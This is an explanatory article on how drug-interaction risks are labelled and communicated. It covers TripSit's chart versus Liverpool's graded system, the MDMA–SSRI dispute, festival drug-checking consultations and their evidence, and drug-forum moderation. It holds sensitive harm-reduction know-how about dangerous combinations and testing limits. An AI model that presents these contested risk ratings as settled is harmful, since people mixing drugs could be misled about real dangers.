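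The team grades the evidence separately. In 2017, Seden, Gibbons and colleagues, in *Development of an evidence evaluation and synthesis system for drug-drug interactions*, described how this works:

1. Assessors give each study a starting grade. A randomised trial starts at 1 (high), a controlled study of drug levels in the body at 2, an observational study at 3, and a single case report at 4 (very low). A prediction from how the body processes the drugs also starts at 4.
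2. They lower the grade for weaknesses such as too few participants, and raise it for a large effect, such as one drug doubling the body's exposure to the other.
3. Two people grade independently, a team of four settles on the result, and a fifth person checks it.
4. The team then chooses a colour by asking, "is it safe to co-administer both drugs?"

Seden and colleagues applied this to HIV and malaria medicines. Of the 112 pairs in their table for one class of HIV medicines, 105 are green, all with the lowest evidence grade. Those ratings can still be reasonable, because pharmacologists can have good reason to expect no interaction between two drugs that the body clears by different routes, even if nobody has tested them together. But a doctor who sees the grade knows that green is a prediction in these cases.

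Liverpool also publishes its changes. HIV Drug Interactions' *Website updates* (2026), dated 31 August, listed 19 added medicines, one removal and several colour changes. The team moved benzonatate, a cough medicine, from green to yellow with three HIV medicines because another database had linked it to a dangerous heart rhythm. They moved another pair from red to amber to match similar pairs.

| Feature | Liverpool | TripSit |
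|---|---|---|
| What the label describes | What to do about the pair | How harmful the pair is and, if low risk, how the effects combine |
| Grade for evidence | Four levels | None |
| Who decides | Two assessors, a team of four and a fifth checker | Volunteers, with no set number of reviewers |
| Record of changes | Dated notices with reasons | Public edit history and announcements of new versions |

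TripSit is more open in one respect, since anyone can propose an edit and see earlier ones in its code repository, but few people who use the chart will look there. One reader asked under the version 3 announcement why the volunteers had removed serotonin syndrome. That reader could have found the answer in a dated list of changes with reasons.

Checkers built with professional methods can disagree too. *Potential drug-drug interactions of antiretrovirals and antimicrobials detected by three databases* found 292 drug pairs that at least one of three checkers flagged. Liverpool's checker flagged 285 of them, and Micromedex flagged 133. The three agreed more closely on severe interactions. According to Seden and colleagues, regulators can also reach different conclusions from the same data, in which case Liverpool follows the more cautious conclusion.

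### Is MDMA with an SSRI low risk or higher risk?

TripSit labels the combination of MDMA and SSRIs "Low Risk & Decrease". The Alcohol and Drug Foundation calls it "higher risk" because it can increase the risk of serotonin toxicity, and adds that SSRIs may weaken MDMA. The Public Health Agency's leaflet lists fluoxetine, an SSRI, among the medicines "highly likely to cause serious side effects" with other drugs. The Level describes serotonin toxicity as rare but sometimes fatal. A person who takes fluoxetine could read all four and still not know how risky it is to take MDMA.

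The two sides rely on overlapping research. The foundation cites two reviews. One is the 2013 "neglected danger" paper by Dobry, Rice and Sher, which TripSit also lists, though not beside this label. The other is *Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitor Use on 3,4-Methylenedioxymethamphetamine–Assisted Therapy*, by Price, Feduccia and DeBonis (2022). Feduccia also led one of the three papers that TripSit cites for its label, and the 2022 review discusses that paper at length.

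Price and colleagues describe experiments in which healthy volunteers took an SSRI before MDMA. Most of MDMA's psychological effects were weaker, and heart rate, blood pressure and temperature rose less. This supports the foundation's statement that SSRIs may weaken MDMA. If anything, it is evidence against the claim that they raise the risk of serotonin toxicity, because overheating is one of that reaction's main dangers. Chacruna's *How Do Psychiatric Medications Interact with MDMA or Psilocybin?* summarises another review that TripSit cites, which attributes the serotonin toxicity in the published cases, including deaths, to taking MDMA with monoamine oxidase inhibitors. Johns Hopkins Guides' *Harm Reduction and Safety in Recreational Psychedelic Use* calls the reaction "unlikely" with SSRIs.

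This evidence supports calling serotonin toxicity "unlikely", but hardly anything stronger. Nobody developed it in the trials of MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but *MDMA for the Treatment of Negative Symptoms in Schizophrenia* points out that participants had stopped their serotonin-raising medicines first, so those trials barely tested the combination. Experiments that did combine the drugs were small. If 60 volunteers took both drugs and none had a serious reaction, the true risk could still be as high as about 5%.

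Recent data on deaths add some support for TripSit's side. *The impact of antidepressant use on MDMA fatalities* (Rock, Rees and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,328 UK deaths in which toxicologists had found MDMA with 5,312 other drug deaths, matched by age and sex. Petrova (2026) reports in *Antidepressants may offer an unexpected protective effect against fatal MDMA toxicity* that the MDMA group were 40% less likely to have an antidepressant in their bodies, after adjustment for other drugs and for whether the death was intentional. A prescription alone made no significant difference.

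"Protective" is too strong a word for this, because the comparison group had also died from drugs. Some antidepressants, especially the older tricyclics, are dangerous in overdose, so antidepressants could be common in that group because they contributed to the deaths. A better test would compare MDMA users who died with those who survived, but the database contains no survivors. Still, if SSRIs made MDMA much deadlier, one would expect to find them more often in MDMA deaths, and Rock and colleagues found the reverse.

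My reading of the labels, then, would be that they answer different questions.

TripSit's version describes what usually happens when someone takes both drugs, while the foundation's describes a serious reaction that could happen. Both can be right, but neither includes what the reader might do next.

People who expect their antidepressant to weaken MDMA may take more MDMA or stop the antidepressant. The review by Price and colleagues gives reasons against both. In volunteers, the SSRI paroxetine raised the level of MDMA in the blood by 30% while weakening its effects, so people who feel little may have more MDMA in their blood than they think.

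Petrova reports that some people stop their antidepressant to get MDMA's full effect. The Australian "higher risk" label could also lead cautious readers to stop theirs, to avoid the combination. Neither is a good reason to stop, because withdrawal symptoms may affect 30% to 60% of antidepressant users, according to Price and colleagues, and stopping may not restore MDMA's effect. In pooled PTSD trials, 25% of the 16 people who had come off antidepressants to take part recovered after MDMA therapy, compared with 64% of the 34 who had not needed to. The groups were small and not randomised, so something else about the first group may explain the gap.

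### Severity, likelihood and evidence

A reader needs to know how bad the worst outcome is, how likely it is, and how good the evidence is. One label can't convey all three when they point in different directions. These pairs are all "higher risk" on the Australian lists:

| Pair | Harm | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis and SSRIs | Cough, diarrhoea, dizziness, fatigue | No figure given | One cited article, about adolescents |
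| MDMA and SSRIs | Serotonin toxicity, which can kill | Apparently low | Small experiments and a study of deaths |
| MDMA and monoamine oxidase inhibitors | Serotonin toxicity, which can kill | Much higher than with other antidepressants | Case reports, including deaths |

Somebody who has mixed cannabis with an SSRI and only coughed has little reason to take the same label seriously for the third pair.

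Another problem is that the foundation's "unknown" category describes the evidence rather than the harm. The foundation rates LSD with SSRIs "unknown", citing *Drug–drug interactions involving classic psychedelics* (Halman, Kong and colleagues, 2023). That review includes reports on 33 people, most of whom felt weaker effects from LSD. Thirty-three people are too few to rule out a rare danger, so "unknown" is defensible. But the foundation rates psilocybin with SSRIs "lower risk", citing a single trial in healthy people. A separate evidence grade like Liverpool's would show readers how little evidence supports each rating.

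More detail takes longer to read. A report by W3C (2019), a web standards body, defines ten items of information about a drug interaction, which is more than people at a festival are likely to read. Liverpool's own team simplified its system for patients. Its checker for PrEP, medicine that prevents HIV, has three colours, which Saving Lives explains as take together, talk to your prescriber, and do not take together.

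The middle instruction works because a PrEP patient has a prescriber to talk to. Many of TripSit's readers came to it because they were avoiding doctors, so its "Caution" label needs to include more explanation. For MDMA with an SSRI, TripSit could cover most of this in two sentences. It could first explain that the effect is usually weaker and serious reactions seem rare, but the evidence is limited and a reaction can kill. It could then advise readers not to respond to the weaker effect by taking more MDMA or stopping the antidepressant.

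## Drug checking: what is said when the result is handed over

A chart is only useful to people who know which drug they have. Staff at a drug checking service test the sample first. They can also ask what else the person has taken, which medicines they use and how they feel, and base their advice on the answers.

### From the sample to the result

The Loop, a non-profit, opened Britain's first public drug checking service at a music festival in July 2016. *Drug safety testing, disposals and dealing in an English field* (Measham, 2019) describes how a visit worked. People sealed a small sample in a plastic bag, posted it into a locked bin and took an ID number. Volunteer chemists working behind a screen tested the sample with up to three methods, and people came back about an hour after dropping it off.

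The chemists mainly used infrared spectroscopy, in which an instrument shines infrared light on the sample and records which wavelengths it absorbs. Software then looks for the closest match in a library of known substances. For samples this might not identify, such as heavily diluted ones, the chemists also used reagents, which change colour with certain kinds of drug. With ecstasy tablets, they also washed the sample in solvent and estimated the MDMA content from the change in weight.

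All of these methods can miss things. Masterton, Falzon and colleagues (2022), in *A Realist Review of How Community-Based Drug Checking Services Could Be Designed*, found that services struggle with low concentrations and complicated mixtures, and that some tests give false positives and negatives. Low concentrations are probably the biggest worry, because infrared can overlook a drug that makes up a few per cent of a powder, and that much fentanyl or nitazene (another family of very strong synthetic opioids) can be enough to kill. Many services therefore add test strips, which are much more sensitive than infrared but use antibodies that detect only one drug or a group of close relatives.

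A result applies only to the sample somebody brought in. The next tablet may be stronger, and a badly mixed powder can be weak in one corner of the bag and deadly in another.

Laboratory testing can give better results than a quick test, but it takes longer. *Evaluation of the New South Wales Music Festival Drug Checking Trial* (Cairns, Raubenheimer and colleagues, 2026) assessed a government service that ran at 12 Australian festivals from March 2025 to February 2026. Analysts sent unclear samples to a laboratory after the event, but because the service was anonymous, they could not give the later results to the people who had brought the samples. The laboratory work could improve public warnings, but visitors had to make their decisions using the quick test.

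### Who talks, and what they ask

At The Loop's English festivals, health professionals explained the result. In 2017 the teams included doctors, nurses, pharmacists, psychiatrists, social workers and drug workers, according to Measham and Turnbull (2021), in *Intentions, actions and outcomes*. The conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes in the 2016 pilot and followed a fixed structure:

1. Staff read out a warning that all drug use carries risks and that the service doesn't encourage it.
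2. They asked about the person's medical history, past drug use, and current use of alcohol, drugs and medicines.
3. They asked what the seller had called the sample and what the person thought it was, then explained what the test had found and how far to trust it.
4. They gave advice based on all of this, including on combinations that worried them.
5. They answered questions, offered a referral to a local drugs service, and offered to take any other drugs the person wanted to give up, which the police would destroy.

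Asking about medicines is especially useful. Someone who learns that their sample is MDMA and mentions an antidepressant can find out immediately which kind it is and what that means for combining the two, whereas they would already need to know the kind to use TripSit's chart.

Of the visitors in 2016, 62.9% had already drunk alcohol that day and 43% had taken another drug. This was despite the service closing at 8 pm to avoid the most intoxicated part of the day, and staff asking anyone who was too intoxicated to come back later. Staff therefore had to advise visitors on drugs already in their bodies as well as the ones they planned to take.

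In New South Wales, trained peer workers from NUAA, an organisation of people who use drugs, led the conversation. Clinicians were available if needed. The median visit took 19 minutes. Of the people who came, 68.5% had never discussed drug use with a health or harm-reduction professional. Previous contact was even rarer at the English services, where only 3.6% of visitors in 2017 had spoken to a health professional about their alcohol or drug use.

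None of these evaluations compares peers with health professionals, so it isn't clear who does this better. A pharmacist will probably know more about interactions with prescribed medicines, but the advice depends on the person giving an accurate account of what they take. Masterton and colleagues report that people who use drugs feel more comfortable discussing personal information with staff who have used drugs themselves. They also report that some governments prefer health professionals because they seem easier to regulate. Their realist review of 133 sources examines what makes a service work, for whom and in which circumstances, and finds that fear of the police can outweigh everything else. In one survey they cite, over 94% of people said they wouldn't use a drug checking service if they might be arrested.

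### How services word uncertainty

The Loop chose its words partly for legal reasons. British officials and police preferred "safety testing" to "drug checking", because "checking" reminded them of a checklist and encouraging a crime is itself a crime in the UK. Their preference is slightly odd, since "safety" is the more reassuring word.

Staff at Insite, a supervised injection facility in Vancouver, had a better way to explain a negative fentanyl test. They said that the strip tested only for fentanyl and that the drug could still contain something else, possibly even stronger (Karamouzian, Dohoo and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation of a fentanyl drug checking service*). This is much more useful than "We can't be completely sure", which is just as honest, because it gives the result, the limit of the test and the remaining danger.

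Crew's *Realist review of factors which impact the use of community-based drug checking*, a plain-language briefing on the realist review, recommends explaining uncertainty openly and discussing the result as part of a wider conversation about risk. Masterton and colleagues found evidence that people will still use an incomplete test if they understand its limits and think it is useful, though services may fear that admitting those limits will put people off.

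People don't always remember the result they are given. In an evaluation summarised in Lisbon Addictions' *What you might do versus what you actually do*, 84% of people correctly recalled the result when they expected MDMA and the test found it. That fell to 63% when the test found a different drug and no MDMA, and to 25% when the result was inconclusive. People were worst at remembering the result that called for the most caution. A take-home card stating the result and what the test couldn't rule out would be cheap to try.

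### Combinations nobody chose

A sample sometimes contains several drugs, so a person who thinks they are taking one is taking a combination. Falzon, Parkes and colleagues report in *It would really support the wider harm reduction agenda across the board* that street opioids in Canada increasingly contain xylazine, an animal sedative, or benzodiazepines, a mixture known as "benzo-dope". In Scotland, street benzodiazepines often look like licensed diazepam tablets but can be stronger, and nitazenes have turned up in counterfeit tablets of the painkiller oxycodone.

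Suppose someone buys heroin that also contains a benzodiazepine, and plans to drink. If they look up heroin with alcohol, they will find a warning about two depressants, but they would be taking three. Not knowing about the benzodiazepine also matters in an emergency, because naloxone works only on the opioid, so the person may start breathing again but stay unconscious. Breathing is the sign to watch while an ambulance comes, and a friend who expects the person to wake up could wrongly conclude that the naloxone has failed.

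Testing reveals a combination only if the test can detect the second drug. A fentanyl strip dipped into "benzo-dope" will show the fentanyl but miss the benzodiazepine, so someone who has used a drug checking service may still not know they have a combination.

In the New South Wales trial, a small share of samples contained a combination the person had not chosen. Of 1,435 samples where staff or visitors recorded whether the result matched expectations, 88.9% contained only the expected drug, 5.0% contained it along with something unexpected, 3.0% contained only something unexpected, and 3.0% gave inconclusive results. The 5.0% figure is uncertain because it represents 72 samples, but the analysts' records list two substances in only 39. Some of the extra substances were fairly harmless, such as sugar or creatine.

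The most alarming case was a sample submitted as cocaine that contained heroin. Somebody who buys cocaine may have no tolerance to opioids, and no reason to carry naloxone or ask a friend to watch their breathing. If they are also drinking, they would be combining heroin with alcohol, which the Public Health Agency lists as an especially risky mixture. Even accurate advice about cocaine with alcohol would not prepare them for an opioid overdose.

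A substitute can cause the same problem even when the bag contains only one drug. At two English festivals in 2017, chemists found N-ethylpentylone, a long-lasting stimulant, in samples sold as MDMA. TripSit's 27 labels for MDMA don't apply to N-ethylpentylone.

Advice about mixing has to start from what the sample contains. Staff can then ask what else is in the person's body and judge the actual combination. Without a test, the buyer is only guessing what the drug is, so good advice should still hold if the guess is wrong. Peer workers in New South Wales appear to have followed this principle when they gave naloxone to 21.6% of visitors, although people expected an opioid in only two of the samples.

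### What festival visitors did afterwards

Measham's paper covers 230 consultations over four days at the 2016 festival, which had a capacity of 25,000. Visitors came in groups of about four, so the staff spoke to roughly 900 people. Nearly one in five samples was not what the seller had claimed.

After hearing the result, 21.3% of visitors handed over more of their drugs for destruction. Two thirds did so when the sample was not what they thought they had bought, compared with 9.1% when it was. Staff saw this happen, so it is evidence at the fourth step of the ladder described earlier. But it mostly involved fakes and substitutes, and giving up plaster sold as ecstasy doesn't show that anyone became more careful about mixing drugs. Some visitors also talked about switching to alcohol instead.

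Drug-related hospital admissions from the festival fell from 19 in 2015 to one in 2016, but Measham acknowledges that the pilot could not show what caused the drop. Paramedics had also become more confident about treating people on site, so some patients who would have gone to hospital in 2015 may have stayed in the medical tent. Admissions for other reasons rose from 40 to 49, which raises the question of whether staff classified cases the same way in both years.

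For the follow-up study, Measham and Turnbull used data from three English festivals in 2017, where The Loop gave results to 1,482 groups totalling 3,498 people. One person in each group answered questions about what they intended to do. Of these 1,482 people, 657 left an email address, 526 of the addresses worked, and 130 people completed a survey at least three months later.

| Response | Intended at the consultation | Recalled in the follow-up |
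|---|---|---|
| **When the sample was the expected drug** | 1,146 people | 108 people |
| Take less than planned | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Take the planned amount | 43.1% | 42.6% |
| Take more than planned | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Be more careful about mixing | 39.0% | 29.4% |
| **When it was something else** | 159 people | 19 people |
| Hand over drugs for destruction (observed by staff) | 20.8% | 21.1% |
| Be more careful about mixing | 17.6% | 5.3% |

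The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the consultation and the follow-up on nine of their ten measures, and suggest that intentions may predict what people do. That is plausible for taking less, but the percentages make it look more certain than it is. The surveys were anonymous, so nobody could check whether the people who said they would take less were the ones who did. Fewer than 9% of the original respondents completed the follow-up, and the close match on destruction depends on four people out of 19.

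What people intended and what they recalled doing differed significantly only for alerting friends to the result, but the two also matched less closely for mixing than for taking less. Among people whose sample was as expected, the share who recalled being more careful about mixing was about ten percentage points below the share who had intended to be. On the published counts, that gap is of borderline statistical significance. One reason may be that people can decide how much of a tested drug to take soon after leaving the tent, but decide whether to mix later in the evening, after the first drug or a few drinks.

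At follow-up, 32.3% of respondents said they were still more careful about mixing drugs, which is some sign of a lasting effect. But the visitors who answered the follow-up may have been those who liked the service most, and 15.7% of them said they hadn't used drugs since the festival.

Valente, Martins and colleagues (2023) used a much shorter gap at Portugal's Boom Festival, surveying people at the event three days after they received their results. Fewer than half of those who submitted samples answered (145 of 343). The evaluation presented at Lisbon also found that people's intentions were broadly similar to what they later reported doing, but it too relied on self-reports.

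Measham is the unpaid director of The Loop and so has an interest in the results. In Ratcliffe's *New evidence of positive outcomes from festival drug checking* (2021), the drug researcher Monica Barratt welcomed the follow-up study but called for higher response rates, direct measures of harm and comparison with control groups.

### Did planning to use less prevent overdoses in Vancouver?

Insite's clients differed greatly from festival visitors. Most were heavy users of injected drugs, and many had unstable housing. Karamouzian and colleagues analysed 1,411 drug checks done there between July 2016 and June 2017. The data were anonymous and one client could test many times, so the checks can't be counted as separate people. Only about 1% of visits included a check, and about 80% of the checks found fentanyl.

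When a check before use found fentanyl, clients planned to take less in 142 cases and did not in 249. When it found none, they planned to take less in seven cases and did not in 115. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups:

(142 / 249) ÷ (7 / 115) ≈ 9.4

The published odds ratio is 9.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.25 to 20.65. The percentages planning to take less were 36.3% and 5.7%, so clients were about six times as likely to plan this, not nine times. An odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is fairly common.

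Clients planned to throw the drug away much less often, in 11.5% of cases after a positive result and 7.5% after a negative one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that many clients were dependent, couldn't afford a replacement and had no fentanyl-free supply. A conversation that offers only the choice between taking the drug and throwing it away would not help most of these people.

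The other well-known result is that the odds of overdose were lower when clients planned to take less (odds ratio 0.41, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.89). This is an association, and the researchers did not adjust it for other differences between the groups, the biggest of which is when the drug was checked. Most checks took place after the client had used the drug, sometimes perhaps because they had just overdosed. Of the 120 overdoses, 113 were among clients who had the drug checked after using it.

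The published counts suggest that the timing of the check could explain the whole association. Clients planned to take less in about 156 cases, and in 149 of those they had the drug checked before using it. So the 0.41 mostly compares people who tested before using with people who tested afterwards. The apparent benefit disappears in a fairer comparison, because the overdose rate was 4.5% among clients who planned to take less and 2.0% among all clients who found fentanyl before using, whether or not they planned to take less.

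The numbers are too small to show that planning to take less was useless or harmful, and taking less of an opioid does lower the risk of overdose. But the 0.41 adds very little to what we already know from pharmacology.

### The systematic review and newer evaluations

This matters because the evidence depends so heavily on the Vancouver study. The systematic review *Drug checking services for people who use drugs* (Maghsoudi and colleagues, 2022; online 2021) included 90 studies, and Vancouver's was the only one that linked intentions to health, according to an extract in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Checking Services*. Of the 90 studies, 31 looked at behaviour, and 79 were cross-sectional, meaning that they did not follow people over time.

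The reviewers conclude that drug checking appears to influence people's intentions and behaviour, particularly after an unexpected or worrying result. That seems right, since the same pattern appears in many places. How much it changes behaviour is far less certain. The share of partygoers who said that results affected their drug use ranged from 16% in the Netherlands in 1996 to 87% in New Zealand in 2018–19, and the New Zealand study had only 47 participants. One Australian study found that people had higher odds of changing their plans after an unexpected result, but the confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 8.16, so the result is also compatible with no effect.

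The largest recent evaluation is from New South Wales, where 1,846 people used the service at 12 festivals and analysts tested 1,475 samples. When a sample contained only the expected drug, people planned to use it as intended 76.7% of the time. When it contained only something unexpected, 30.0% said they would discard it and 37.5% said they would use less, although this group had just 40 samples. Some people also planned to be cautious after an inconclusive result, with 18.8% intending to discard the sample and 31.3% to use less.

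Cairns and colleagues also compared hospital figures with those from the same festivals in the previous two years, where available. Drug-related presentations fell from 3.6 to 2.3 per festival day, and intensive care admissions fell too. The researchers could not compare deaths because coroners were still investigating some of them.

This is encouraging, but the conversations alone are unlikely to have caused a fall of about 36%. The service's 1,846 visitors were about 0.6% of the festivals' combined attendance of 311,769. Public warnings could have helped many more people, and data from the service informed eight of the ten drug warnings the state issued during the trial. Weather, line-ups and the strength of the drugs on sale also change from year to year.

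One case shows how a service can reduce hospital transfers by giving carers better information, without changing anybody's drug use. A man went to the festival's medical centre with unexpected symptoms after taking capsules, and staff sent a leftover capsule to the analysts. It contained MDMA. Because the medical team knew this, they observed and treated him on site. They reported that they would otherwise have sent him to hospital by ambulance. He also gave up the remaining capsule.

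### Has anyone tested the advice about mixing?

None of these studies separates the effects of advice about combinations from those of the test result. Visitors got both in the same conversation, so when somebody later reports being more careful about mixing drugs, there is no way to tell which one persuaded them.

In the English data, people more often planned to be more careful about mixing when their sample was the expected drug (39.0%) than when it was something else (17.6%). The shock of an unexpected result can't explain this difference, but the conversation might. Another possible explanation is that people who had just thrown their drugs away had nothing left to mix. *Drug use, harm-reduction practices and attitudes* describes a smaller pilot by Measham in two UK cities, in which 35.4% reported being more careful about mixing, while only 6.9% disposed of the rest of their drug. In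 this pilot too, everyone had both the test and the advice, so their effects can't be separated.

Cairns and colleagues asked about a range of intentions, and the four most common were spacing out doses, drinking more water, keeping cool and seeking help if unwell. Not mixing drugs was also on the list but was less common. That might mean the advice about mixing was less persuasive, or that fewer people had planned to mix.

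WEDINOS, a Welsh service, tests samples posted from across the UK and gives no individual consultation. Researchers could ask its users and visitors to a face-to-face service the same questions about mixing, then compare the answers. The two groups would differ in other ways, so a randomised trial would be better. Withholding a warning about a dangerous pair would be unethical, so a service could give everyone the usual conversation and also give a randomly chosen half a written summary of their own combination. A few days later, it could ask everyone what they had taken.

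### Does testing reassure people falsely or encourage drug use?

Critics have argued for decades that testing gives illegal drugs a "shine of safety", as the addiction specialist Adam Winstock and colleagues put it in 2001. They were concerned partly because a quick test in a tent can be wrong. But a correct result can mislead too. Someone who learns that their tablet really is MDMA may relax, although MDMA can kill and the test doesn't account for the antidepressant they took that morning. Measham lists a related criticism, that testing draws attention to contaminants and away from bingeing and mixing drugs.

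A reassuring result needs a warning attached. Insite recorded five clients who overdosed although their drugs tested negative for fentanyl. All five had tested their drugs after using them, so the result can't have encouraged them to use, but the same result beforehand might have encouraged someone else.

The evidence is mildly reassuring that testing doesn't lead people to take more. In New South Wales, 3.9% of responses were plans to use more and 17.2% were plans to use less. In the English follow-up, among people whose drug was what they expected, 6.5% recalled taking more than planned and 41.7% recalled taking less. The University of Liverpool's *Drug checking services make festivals safer, research shows* reports that, on balance, The Loop's services between 2016 and 2018 did not lead people to consume larger quantities. These figures include no control group, so they can't show what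 the same people would have done without the test. But the differences are large enough that a net encouraging effect seems unlikely.

The effect on people who never visit is harder to judge. Measham argues that a service is unlikely to increase drug use much, because everyone who brings a sample already has the drug, but this doesn't cover somebody who buys drugs because they know they can test them later. Nearly three quarters of the follow-up respondents said they were more likely to look out for festivals that offered testing, so the service does influence people's plans, though not necessarily their drug use. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, which has had a national testing system since 1992. Measham cites research that found fairly stable rates of drug use and drug deaths there, and both compared well with other European countries. These countries differ in many other ways,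 but a large increase in drug use would have been hard to miss.

Supporters can also point to deaths that a warning might have prevented. In December 2014, the Dutch system found PMMA, a more toxic relative of MDMA, in pink tablets with a Superman logo. The authorities warned the public on national television, and nobody in the Netherlands died from them. Britain had no national drug-checking service and issued no advance warning, and four people died there after taking similar tablets. This is one episode, and chance could have played a part, but buyers could not have avoided this harm by reading about MDMA.

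Selection may also work in the services' favour by bringing in people who have more to gain from testing than careful users do. In *Who uses drug checking services*, Measham and Simmons (2022) found that people who visited the services at English festivals in 2018 used drugs in riskier ways than festival-goers in general. Both researchers were unpaid staff at The Loop.

The argument has affected which services are available. The Loop's festival testing relied on the goodwill of local police and stopped after the Home Office intervened in 2023, according to *Welfare first*. Queensland's drug-checking services closed in April 2025 when the state government ended their funding.

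For combinations, false reassurance is a more serious worry than encouragement, and nobody has measured it directly. Services could test for it by asking people, as they leave, whether their result means that the drug is safe to take with alcohol or their medicines. If many said yes, services would know that the conversation had failed and could change the wording that day.

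## Drug forums: how members and moderators decide what may be said about mixing

Few people who are about to mix drugs have a testing service nearby. On a forum, they can describe which drugs they have, what they have already taken and which medicines they use, and other members can ask for more detail. But the answers come from strangers, and moderators have to decide which ones to leave up.

Bluelight, an international drug forum, lists 468,800 members, and Reddit's r/Drugs had over a million subscribers in 2024. *Online drug user-led harm reduction in Hungary* (Móró and Rácz, 2013) reviews Daath, a Hungarian site about psychedelics, after ten years of participant observation. Daath had about 8,500 registered members at the time. Of those, 59% had never commented, and 564 people wrote all 10,205 of the previous year's comments. An answer to one person's question about mixing therefore reaches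 many people who didn't ask it and whose health or drugs may be different.

### Getting a question past the rules

Newcomers to Daath must pass a test before they can post. The software draws 12 questions from a pool of 64 on psychedelics, harm reduction and the forum's rules, and offers three answers to each. Anyone who gets a question wrong fails, but can try again immediately with new questions. Someone guessing every answer would pass about once in 531,000 attempts. The operators aim for a pass rate of about half. If that is the rate per attempt, people get roughly 94% of the questions right, since 0.944¹² ≈ 0.5, and most of those who fail have made a single mistake. The test is probably better at keeping out careless people than people who are wrong about a particular combination.

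Daath also makes members wait three to five minutes between comments and allows only 8 to 12 comments a day. Móró and Rácz explain that these limits encourage considered posts and are meant as a hint that drugs shouldn't be central to anyone's life. The limits are sensible for someone planning what to take next weekend, but someone who has already mixed drugs and feels worse could run out of comments when they most need to answer questions.

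Daath's bigger limitation is that it generally excludes opioids, cocaine, amphetamines and prescription drugs. Móró and Rácz admit that the division is rather arbitrary, but say it discourages people from using drugs with greater risks of overdose and addiction. The exclusion also leaves little room for questions about taking an opioid with a benzodiazepine, one of the combinations most likely to kill.

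Reddit's drug communities cover more drugs but are stricter about easy questions. Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Challenges in Content Moderation for People Who Use Drugs (PWUD)*, interviewed seven moderators from r/Drugs, r/researchchemicals and r/MDMA, mostly through Reddit messages. Several said their communities have a rule that people should search for an answer before posting. Moderators restrict posts that lack detail and questions that are easy to look up, because these can bury more complicated discussions. Automated replies direct people to references such as Erowid and TripSit. Someone who asks only whether two drugs mix may therefore get a link instead of a conversation. Moderators sometimes help people get past what one called the "junk filter", for example by advising them to mention what they have already read.

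The rule against helping anyone get drugs is much less flexible. The guidelines quoted by Wang and colleagues ban requesting, mentioning or giving sources, even in private messages, and add: "If in doubt, then DON'T." Reddit also prohibits this and has closed communities for it, so moderators often give offenders long or permanent bans. They do let members discuss where to get testing kits.

### Leave the post up or take it down?

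One moderator told Wang and colleagues that they used to remove any post in which someone said they took opioids with benzodiazepines or alcohol. The moderator later came to think that several members calling the mixture a bad idea might persuade the person more than a single removal notice would. Leaving the post up also lets silent readers see the warnings. The danger is that until somebody replies, those readers see only a person who takes the mixture and is well enough to write about it.

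Moderators are stricter about dangerous advice than about risky plans. One said they would remove a comment recommending a very large amount of an opioid related to tramadol to someone with no tolerance. Another objected to members who play down the harms of combining drugs. The distinction seems sound, because people can correct a risky plan if they can see it, but someone may follow lethal advice before anyone corrects it.

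*Vernacular and discursive harm reduction* (Gilles, 2025) describes a community that had to work out this distinction under pressure. Gilles observed French-language drug communities on Discord, a chat platform, for about ten hours a week over 14 months. Her paper focuses on a server she calls Blue between November 2020 and March 2021, when its membership was growing very quickly. She also became a moderator of Blue, which gave her access to the moderators' private discussions but meant she was studying a group she helped to run.

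In November 2020, a member of Blue promoted mixtures that others considered dangerous, including MDMA with dextromethorphan, and invited a young user to take drugs with him in person. The server's "experts", members trusted to correct drug information, thought that contradicting him wasn't enough. But the moderators preferred dialogue to punishment and decided each case by consensus. They did not ban him until January. He was the first person they had excluded for his influence on others.

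Between December and March, the moderators made the rules much stricter. In early January they stopped members from giving precise doses, partly because the community might be held responsible for an accident. In March they published a rule that began, "Do not give information which you are unsure about." Another rule required members to separate verifiable facts from beliefs. The moderators also decided that they couldn't punish someone for regularly taking dangerous mixtures, but could stop them from describing the mixtures in detail.

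This rule does nearly the opposite of leaving the post up for others to answer. Blue's moderators had a reason for it, because they had watched people repeatedly announce dangerous plans, ignore everyone's advice and possibly inspire imitators. But if people aren't allowed to describe what they are taking, others can't warn them about it. A reasonable compromise would be to allow the question once, answer it plainly, and close the thread if the person only wants an audience.

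### Who corrects the errors?

Forum members do much of the correcting. *Web-Based Forums for People Experiencing Substance Use or Gambling Disorders*, a scoping review of support forums, includes an exchange in which one user suggests cannabis for codeine addiction and another quickly warns, "be careful with rubbish advice." Nine of the 14 papers in the review covered forums with moderators, but it was unclear how actively those moderators dealt with misinformation.

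On Blue, members also used outside sources, including TripSit's chart, to settle arguments. When somebody asked how to take datura, a poisonous plant that causes delirium, another member advised against it "unless you want to die or end up in a psychiatric hospital" and linked to an account on another forum. A link gives readers something to check, but copying the same reference between forums can make one source look like several independent ones.

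Siuda and Matuszewski (2026), in *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, collected 1,767,568 posts from Hyperreal, Poland's largest drug forum, and identified 159,145 that discussed drugs in a medical context. Four psychiatrists graded 25 of these, chosen to cover a range of drugs and topics, including combinations. They rated the overall quality as moderate and gave the lowest scores for safety, especially for guidance on doses and encouragement to consult a specialist.

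Twenty-five hand-picked posts can't show how often Hyperreal's members are wrong. The psychiatrists also graded individual posts, so a bad answer would score badly even if the next reply corrected it. The low score for recommending specialists is still worrying. Many people turn to peers because they distrust doctors, but a forum should still advise them to check a particular medicine with a pharmacist.

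### How Erowid chooses experience reports

Forum threads often contain people's accounts of what happened when they took a drug. Erowid collects such accounts in a searchable archive and reviews them before treating them as permanent. Erowid's *Experience Report Reviewing* (2002) explains the system it introduced in 2000:

1. A trained reviewer reads the report, sorts it by drug and type of experience, edits it lightly and gives it a rating.
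2. If the reviewer approves it, the report goes online but still needs approval from a more senior reviewer.
3. If the first reviewer rejects it, the report stays offline, and a senior reviewer must agree before it is permanently deleted.

Erowid has since added an initial sorting stage. According to its volunteer page, at least two people, usually three, now read each report before publication.

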